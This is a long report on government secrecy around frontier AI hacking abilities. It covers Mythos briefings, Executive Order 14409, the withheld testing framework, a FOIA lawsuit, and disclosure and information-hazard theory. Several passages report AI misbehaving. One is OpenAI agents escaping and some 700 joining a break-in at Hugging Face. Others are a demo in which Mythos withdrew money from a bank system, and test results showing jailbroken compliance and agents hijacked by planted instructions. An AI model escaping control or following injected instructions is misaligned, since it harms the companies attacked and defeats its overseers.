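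Politico's *What to know about the AI models that are jolting Washington* reported that many of the flaws found by Mythos and by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were not yet public. This is usual in computer security. Under a practice called coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can repair it, and tells the public after an agreed delay.

Congress learned more in private. On 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A committee aide described the topics, which included the risk to critical infrastructure and Chinese efforts to copy American models, but not what the companies had said about them. The committee's members had a closed briefing on Mythos in May. A source told CyberScoop that members had asked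 whether the federal government was using the model, and where CISA stood. Even the committee responsible for CISA seems not to have known who in the government had access to Mythos.

Politicians who attended closed sessions described them vividly. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, saw Anthropic tell Mythos to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. The model did so and then repaired the flaw. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," he said afterwards, as quoted in The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model*. Lou Correa, another member, told Politico that the model had easily broken into his own bank account. These descriptions do not show whether the bank was real or a mock-up, or what Mythos knew about it beforehand. Garbarino thought 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going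 on.

Some of what lawmakers found most frightening was already public. In the same week as the April briefings, members saw how AI models with bypassed safeguards could help with violent attacks. Andy Ogles, who was there, told reporters that most of what they saw was "readily off the shelf and easy to access".

### Senator Warner's account

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing for stricter rules before he mentioned the NSA's tests. On 3 June, the day after President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary checks of new models, Warner told the Treasury secretary that a purely voluntary system would endanger the banks and national security, FedScoop reported.

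He repeated the argument on 11 June, at a public hearing about innovation and affordability. He said that within hours the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*), and gave as his source General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the US military's Cyber Command. The witnesses listed in the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) were a trade association lawyer and three people from research institutes, so there was no witness from the NSA or Anthropic to confirm or correct the statement.

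Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* has a longer version of the remark, in which Warner says "thank God it was Anthropic" and warns against relying on voluntary tests when a less ethical chief executive might be in charge. Warner was thus using the break-in as an example to argue for compulsory testing. The account may still be true, but someone making that argument has little reason to dwell on the qualifications.

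The Economist quoted the remark, and over the following weekend people on social media turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then warned against taking Warner literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he thought the result surely depended on "using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions" and said he should have added caveats.

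Later that month an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, saying that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive government systems together and that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours. This did not mean that Mythos could have exploited them in that time, because an attacker who has found a flaw must still reach the system, make the flaw work and avoid detection. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

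Even the basic facts of the test remain uncertain. Straight Arrow describes the NSA using Mythos to probe its own classified networks. Virtual Uncle assumes, without naming a source, that the NSA worked on replicas. International Business Times ran the headline *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, but the article notes that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. The official's version is probably the safest to believe because it claims less and comes from someone apparently familiar with the test. But the official is anonymous, and the account leaves out how many systems were vulnerable and whether the government has since repaired them.

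### Specialists who thought the alarm overstated

Several security specialists thought the reaction to Warner's words was exaggerated. Jake Williams, in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), pointed out that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before any flaw in it is useful. Such networks are kept separate from the internet for this reason. Adrian Sanabria, also an adviser to the security firm IANS, said there was considerable evidence that Mythos needed an expert's direction to find significant flaws, and that he had seen none to the contrary.

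If Sanabria is right, the main concern is foreign intelligence services and skilled criminals, who already have experts. If Mythos can do the work alone, as Anthropic has said, there are many more possible attackers. A full record of the NSA's test might largely settle the question, because it would show how much the testers had to do themselves.

More than 100 security specialists and company leaders told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They wanted the government to lift its order that Anthropic keep its newest models from foreign nationals. Anthropic had responded to the order by switching the models off for everyone. If other models are nearly as good, Mythos is less exceptional but the wider danger is hardly smaller, because holding back Mythos protects people less than it seems to.

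Anthropic's report on misuse supports them to some extent. In the hacking cases it describes, the attackers used the company's more widely available models. The company found no malicious hacking with Mythos, though strict limits on that model may be part of the reason. Still, the best public evidence of actual harm concerns models that received much less publicity. Anthropic also thinks that commentators pay too much attention to AI that discovers new ways into a system, and that the greater danger is AI speeding up every stage of an attack, from choosing targets to sorting the stolen data.

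### What an ordinary reader can find

The rules are in some ways harder to find out about than the dangers. The government's checks on new models before release are public knowledge, but the threshold in its cyber test is classified. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Warner is vice-chair of the committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, so the public is unlikely to learn more about these standards than he can.

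The table sets out what someone without a clearance or contacts in the industry could find by early December 2026.

| Information | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Codebreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the risk exists | Yes, from companies, politicians and the press | Yes, from Bengio and colleagues and from the companies | Yes, especially since Anthropic published its attack on HAWK in July |
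| How large and near it is | Partly. Companies publish counts of flaws, but specialists disagree about how much expert help a model needs | Very little. Anthropic no longer rules out meaningful help to skilled users, but gives no probability | Partly. Published attacks come with estimates of the computing work required, but nobody outside knows what remains unpublished |
| The evidence | A good deal from companies and their partners, very little from government tests | Some test scores and five cases without names, which outsiders cannot check | Strong for published attacks, because cryptographers can check the mathematics |
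| The method | Often available after repair, secret before it | Withheld on purpose | Available for HAWK, which was not yet in use |
| The rules and people that decide | The agencies' names and the voluntary checks are public, the test threshold is secret | Companies describe their filters and bans in outline, and judge individual cases in private | Anthropic has said that it told the government and industry partners first, but two members of Congress still had to ask for a classified briefing |

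## Secrecy by law: classification and the government's tests of AI models

The US government has classified its test for dangerous hacking abilities in AI models, so most people will never see it. Officials also withhold reports, rules and lists of companies connected with model testing, but their legal grounds for doing so are much less clear.

### Classification and other kinds of secrecy

An authorised official can classify information only after judging that its release could damage national security. The official marks it Confidential if the likely result is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The main rules come from a 2009 executive order and apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a dangerous discovery that a laboratory makes on its own is not automatically classified. The order also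 forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment.

People often use "classified" loosely for other restrictions, which work differently.

| Restriction | Who imposes it | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A government official | Limits information to people with clearance and a need to know | The government's test of cyber abilities |
| Trade secrecy | The company that owns the information | Lets the owner sue anyone who steals or leaks it | How a laboratory trained its model |
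| Contractual confidentiality | The parties to an agreement | Binds only those who agreed to it | An outside evaluator's promise not to publish without permission |
| Export control | For most commercial technology, the Commerce Department | Limits which countries and foreign nationals may receive something | The June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models |
| Withholding of unclassified information | Whoever holds it | Nothing formal, since the holder just doesn't release it | CAISI's assessments of AI models since June 2026 |

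Several kinds of legal secrecy can apply to one test. Suppose a company lets an agency examine an unreleased model. The model's design is the company's trade secret, the two sides sign a confidentiality agreement, and the agency can classify the score. The company may publish its own trade secrets, but it cannot declassify the score.

Export control restricts access to a thing without making its existence secret. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. The order gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI rules. Nobody had used that power to control access to an AI model before. The public knew that the models existed and roughly what they could do, but for a time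 could not use them.

### The Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. It does not apply to AI companies, so it can reach only what the government has written itself or what companies have given it. The agency has to release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies, and four of them matter here:

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information about national defence or foreign policy.
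- Exemption 3 protects information that another statute specifically shields from release.
- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside government.
- Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that the government could also keep private in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussions that come before a decision.

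If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release the rest wherever it can reasonably separate the two. In a lawsuit, the agency usually provides a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it.

Judges defer heavily to agencies that withhold documents, particularly on national security. In *Accuracy in Media, Inc. v. Department of Defense* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated the established standard that an agency's reason for withholding documents is sufficient if it appears "logical" or "plausible". The agency must describe the documents in reasonable detail, and it loses this deference if there is contrary evidence or a sign of bad faith.

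Agencies often claim Exemptions 1 and 3 together. *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a Justice Department summary of a court ruling, concerns a letter from two senators that the CIA had already released with parts blacked out. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence claimed both exemptions for the parts it withheld. The judge treated both as depending on whether release would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.

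### Atomic secrets and open research

Information usually becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of their materials is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. People call such information "born secret". The government reads the Act as covering even a weapon design that a private citizen works out independently.

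The government tested that reading in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine from publishing it, which American courts almost never do. The judge reasoned that wrongly banning the article would limit free speech, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war.

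In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. Because the case ended early, no appeals court decided whether the government may constitutionally treat a private person's ideas as born secret. The case also showed that barring one magazine from publishing helps little if other people can reach the same conclusions from a library.

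No law makes AI research secret from the moment it is created. In 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining from American research, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which favored openness in university science. The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify it rather than invent a vaguer restriction. Later administrations reaffirmed the policy.

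NSDD-189 protects much less of the research on frontier models, because most of it happens inside companies. The directive expressly distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, which companies ordinarily keep private. Frontier models are neither born secret nor covered by the government's main promise of openness. Until 2026, the government learned about them largely through voluntary agreements.

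### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he thought it might slow American companies down. That version proposed a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the signed order. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to carry out two main tasks, and required them to consult the White House and NIST.

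The agencies' first task was to create a classified test of AI models' advanced cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even a company whose model crosses the threshold has no clear right to learn why.

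The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at virology would apparently not qualify, even though it might be more dangerous than a model that did.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

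The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, though journalists usually describe them as coming before the public release. If the public release follows several weeks after the partners' release, the government may get access well over a month before the public does.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises compulsory licences or permits for new models. However, section 5 of the order expressly preserves any powers officials have under other laws. The export-control order against Anthropic came ten days later.

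The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted that important developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Even before the order, then, the public had no right to information about the government's tests and saw only what officials chose to publish.

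### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June, about a week after the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop releasing its assessments of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this based on unnamed sources, in an article the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

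CAISI kept testing models internally. The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August, but according to ABC News, the centre had still not resumed publication in November. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone classified the assessments. They appear to be withheld but unclassified, in which case the officials who stopped publication could simply allow it again.

One such report from autumn 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of tests. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents running on that model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted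 to divert them from their task.

Such comparisons are hard to find elsewhere, because a company's system card mostly covers its own models. But the DeepSeek report also suited the government, and the commerce secretary cited it as proof that "American AI dominates". A report that an American model could break into banks would have been harder to promote. CAISI's predecessor did publish tests of American models, including Anthropic and OpenAI models that it evaluated jointly with its British counterpart in late 2024, so the June halt ended a practice that had covered American models as well as foreign ones.

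### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not tell reporters what was in it or who had seen it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order classified the test and its threshold, but not the framework. As Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted, the order also did not require anyone to publish the framework.

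The next day, officials went through the document with invited companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Some in the industry had already received a draft and sent back changes. Axios reported that nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final version, so the companies were largely relying on memory.

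The public knows the framework's contents only through people who were briefed on it. They told Axios that it covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but did not clearly define those abilities or risks. One source summarised the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". If that is fair, a company has to guess whether its model is covered before it can decide whether to ask.

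Open models, which anyone can download and run, fall outside the framework. During the 30 days, the developer would keep a covered model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that officials wanted versions as close to launch as possible. Smaller laboratories told Fortune they feared customers would come to prefer closed models with the government's approval.

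Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event about the framework later in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, and Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking for its release.

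According to Axios' sources, the final framework contained no procedure for companies to publicly report harm done by an unreleased model. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical account of its agents' escape in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own analysis of how some 700 agents had joined the attack, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy contrasted these publications with the government's silence, which left people working on a remedy unable to tell whether the official review tested for the same failure. The comparison is a little generous to the companies, because OpenAI could choose what to release, but it shows that people can publish a detailed account of a serious security failure within about six weeks.

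### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for records. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked first for the complete text of the framework. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on. It sought the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government set up in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws. It did not request the classified test or threshold.

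Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also filed a request for the document and called final decisions like this "textbook public records", the Daily Signal reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that Cairncross leads, replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. It was fairly new to records requests and had proposed its rules for handling them only in March, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). By the end of August no agency had produced a record, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

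Protect Democracy wanted the records by 30 September, and its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) gives several reasons. Companies were releasing new models every few weeks, so each one might pass through the review before anyone could examine the rules. California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones. GOLD EAGLE also depended on a law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats, and that law would expire at the end of the month unless Congress extended it. The memorandum cites earlier cases in which judges had made agencies act quickly, including a 2006 case about the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping.

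In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out Protect Democracy's broader complaint that the executive branch was choosing, without any outside oversight, which companies could release their products. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House held that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret and that security tests might contain classified information. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since Protect Democracy had said it did not want the classified parts.

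In mid-September the parties filed a joint report that narrowed the request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as an agreement and says the government then declined to produce key documents despite it.

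The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Protect Democracy posted with its index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI incidents, reports from these documents that ONCD, replying for all four agencies, had found 30 records totalling 60 pages. ONCD withheld every page and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

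| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The claim that the framework is classified is the most surprising, since a White House official had implied in August that it was not. The official may have spoken carelessly, or somebody may have classified the document later, which the rules allow under certain conditions. The framework may also mix procedures with a few classified details, such as the threshold, but then ONCD should be able to release the procedures. ONCD warned of "grave damage to national security", which falls between the usual wording for Secret and for Top Secret,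 so the level of classification is also unclear.

The companies' involvement also makes the claim harder to judge. If officials sent the draft to people without clearances, they evidently did not consider it classified at the time. The August ban on photographs is as consistent with an embarrassing or merely confidential document as with a classified one.

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. The law might cover some of what a laboratory submits, but it is hard to see how it covers seven pages of procedure that the government wrote for companies. The argument for Exemption 5 is similarly weak, because that exemption protects discussion before a decision and the White House had already called the framework complete. Exemption 5 fits the draft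 order from May much better, because that document was a draft and, according to the index, includes discussion with government lawyers.

The case for withholding the partners' names is stronger. The government says they came from confidential customer lists, which companies normally guard, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest foreign spies. But the first of these messages is from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, so the government was already approving partners while it was still writing the rules.

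The index lists no record described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. The only record the government offers on the legal authority for the two programmes is the draft of 24 May, written before the president signed the order. That could mean nobody produced a separate legal analysis, or that the agencies searched too narrowly.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. The "plausible" standard favours the government. Protect Democracy can cite the August remark as contrary evidence, but a remark by an unnamed official to a reporter is not very strong evidence. A judge can read the seven pages in private to settle the matter.

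### The NSA's review of unreleased models

The framework may matter less than what the NSA does in practice. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. He wrote that "the administration has rejected or pulled back several models", compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, and said it was not entirely clear why officials kept it quiet.

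VandeHei says the NSA slowed models, but he attributes the rejections to the administration as a whole. He does not name the models or say when this happened. Some of the cases may already be public. In June, the Commerce Department took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and OpenAI limited its next models to vetted partners at the government's request. If his "several" includes these, he has revealed less than it first appears. Otherwise, the government has been stopping models that the public has not heard of.

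The legal force of a rejection is also unclear. Nothing in section 3 of the order lets the NSA forbid a release, but a company that has seen Anthropic's models disappear within 90 minutes may not want to risk ignoring the agency. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) had argued that the framework was voluntary in name only, and VandeHei's report makes that argument more convincing. An unofficial veto is also harder for outsiders to trace than a refused licence, because a regulator normally has to refuse a licence in a written decision that the applicant can challenge.

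### Publication by Britain's AISI

AISI has no power to block a release either, but it has been more open. It publishes research on its methods and reports on trends across the models it has tested. Some of its findings also appear in the companies' documents, so readers can learn some of what a tester outside the company found. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

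AISI does not publish everything it finds, and it depends on companies for access to their models. It lost some of that access on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although Anthropic had given access to similar American bodies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

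Three weeks later, ONCD reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy with every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relies on a Politico report. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article.

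If that was the policy, it did not shut AISI out completely, since de Zoete said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps the Americans had finished testing that model sooner. The reported request was for AISI to wait its turn, but a developer in a hurry may release its model before that turn comes.

The public loses more because CAISI no longer publishes either. AISI's findings about a model may be published, but when only American agencies test a model, as with Mythos 5.1, outsiders have to rely on what the developer says about its own product.

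### What California and the European Union make companies publish

California and the European Union make companies disclose some of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, or carrying out a serious cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. When they release a new frontier model, the developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and its results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

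Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The description is a little like a Vaughn index, in which a government agency sued for records lists what it withheld and why, except that companies must provide it without being sued.

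Incident reports are less open. A developer normally has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public-records law does not apply to these reports, and the public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

The *AI Washington Report* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, describes the California and New York laws as requiring only disclosure. Illinois has gone further, becoming the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. An audit can test whether a company's statements are true, while a disclosure law mostly ensures that the company makes them. California's SB 53 does, however, penalise false statements.

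European Union rules give regulators much more information about AI models than they give the public. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of its riskiest models. It has to publish only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

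Europeans may therefore read no more about a model than Americans do, but a regulator with legal powers has read the full report. The code also leaves the company to prepare the public summary and, unlike California's law, imposes no general duty to explain each kind of omission to readers.

None of these rules gives the public access to classified information. If the NSA found that a model could hack into power stations, the model's developer could omit that result from its Californian report on national-security grounds, and would have to omit it if it was classified.

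## Information hazards: when publishing a true fact does harm

The usual security reason for keeping a fact about AI secret is that publishing it could help an attacker. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger an "information hazard", a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm itself or enables someone to do harm.

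Calling a fact an information hazard does not settle whether anyone should keep it secret. Street maps help burglars, but nobody wants to ban them. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to ignore the hazard, because information does so much good.

### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom's catalogue has more than 30 types of hazard, including the risk of spoiling a film. Three of them matter most for AI and national security:

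- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the code that exploits a flaw in a bank's software.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a capable person needs in order to work out the details. Merely knowing that someone else has succeeded can help, because it shows that the attempt is worth making.
- An attention hazard comes from publicity. Attackers have countless options, and a public debate about the most dangerous ones can save them the trouble of searching.

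Attention hazards weaken a common defence of publication, that the information was already public. But almost any warning draws attention to something, so the concept is also easy to abuse. Bostrom points out that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an enemy who notices that officials are hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, the rather dull memoir of a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

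Bostrom's definition excludes false information, which can also do harm but usually needs a different remedy. Correcting the false claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach by Mythos, for example, required a more exact account of the test, which secrecy made harder to get.

Embarrassment is a harder case because Bostrom counts it as a hazard. Damage to a reputation is a real harm, and he thinks leaders prolonged the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan because they feared the shame of admitting defeat. But an embarrassing fact does not in itself help anyone attack a country, and US rules forbid officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment. Some documents can be both embarrassing and dangerous. A report that an agency left its network unprotected for years would shame the agency and might also show a hacker where to start. A rough test of the agency's motive for secrecy is whether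 it still objects to publication after it has repaired the network.

### The argument for withholding

Suppose that a laboratory's AI model has found a way into widely used banking software. The argument for keeping the discovery secret needs four premises:

1. The information would help attackers.
2. Attackers would not soon find it themselves.
3. Defenders would gain less from publication than attackers would.
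4. The secret will hold for long enough to be useful.

Much of this reasoning follows a framework from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) for judging whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. The case for secrecy is much weaker if any of the four premises is false, and people have raised serious objections to all of them.

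### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but replacing a whole system may take years. Security specialists now apply the same principle to software and use "security through obscurity" as an insult for systems that depend on attackers' ignorance. They argue that if publishing a fact about a system would help attackers, the designers should have built a better system.

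Kerckhoffs's principle is good advice for designers, but it is less useful to someone who has just found a flaw in software that thousands of banks already run. That software already violates the principle, and until someone repairs it, the banks may have no protection except attackers' ignorance of the flaw. The principle hardly applies in biology, because nobody can change the human body as easily as a cryptographic key.

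How much a published fact helps an attacker also depends on the attacker's skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. A foreign intelligence service may gain little because it has its own experts, and most amateurs cannot follow a technical paper. Ready-made code lets less skilled people use a discovery, and AI models probably extend this to still more people. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a model to turn published fixes for a popular web framework into a working attack in half an hour. This used to take experienced specialists days.

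### Independent rediscovery

Keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect against attackers who already know about it, and AI makes it more likely that two people will find the same flaw. In April 2026 Anand told an online shop about a flaw that let customers order goods for free. The shop replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If ten people had reported it before him, others may have found it and kept quiet. Soon afterwards a researcher agreed with the distributors of Linux, a widely used operating system, to keep another flaw secret for five days. Within hours, other people who had found the same class of flaw published it, before any of the distributors had a fix ready.

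These cases do not show how often rediscovery happens, because when only one researcher finds a flaw, there is no rediscovery to report. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but the statement quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* gives no rate.

There is also some evidence that attackers have not become much faster. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well AI models find software flaws, looked at flaws that attackers were known to be using within 90 days of the public record. The median delay between the record and the flaw's listing as exploited was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. But this delay only measures speed after publication, when attackers were already so fast that they could hardly improve. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how long attackers take to find a flaw that is still secret.

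A better reply from defenders of secrecy is that attackers differ in ability. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people should consider all wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Even if a hostile state has already found the banking flaw, thousands of criminals may not have. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result. They say a researcher should ask what decision would be best if everyone in the field made it. But if the hostile state is already using the flaw, keeping it secret from criminals also leaves the state's victims unaware of it.

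### What defenders gain

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. The prospect of publicity also makes companies work faster. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper about reporting flaws in AI systems, cites earlier research that found disclosure greatly sped up companies' fixes.

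Under coordinated disclosure, the few people who can repair the software learn about the flaw in private, which reduces what defenders gain from immediate publication. Defenders still gain something, because a bank that hears about a flaw can sometimes switch off the affected service before a repair exists.

Private warnings do not guarantee repairs. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for only 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably recent, and some projects may have made repairs without telling the company. Still, the backlog weakens the argument that secrecy gives maintainers enough time. It equally weakens the argument for immediate publication, since publishing thousands of flaws would not give volunteers more time to fix them.

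Some dangers have no good repair. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. They also describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, which was expensive and slow. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

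### Leaks and the unilateralist's curse

Secrets leak most easily when their holders need to tell more people. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind many websites, gave 18 hours' notice of fixes for two serious flaws. OpenAI and its partners had been working on the problem for about two months. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, someone then accidentally released a video of an attack, which let others work out the method, and a security company published its version of the fix six hours early.

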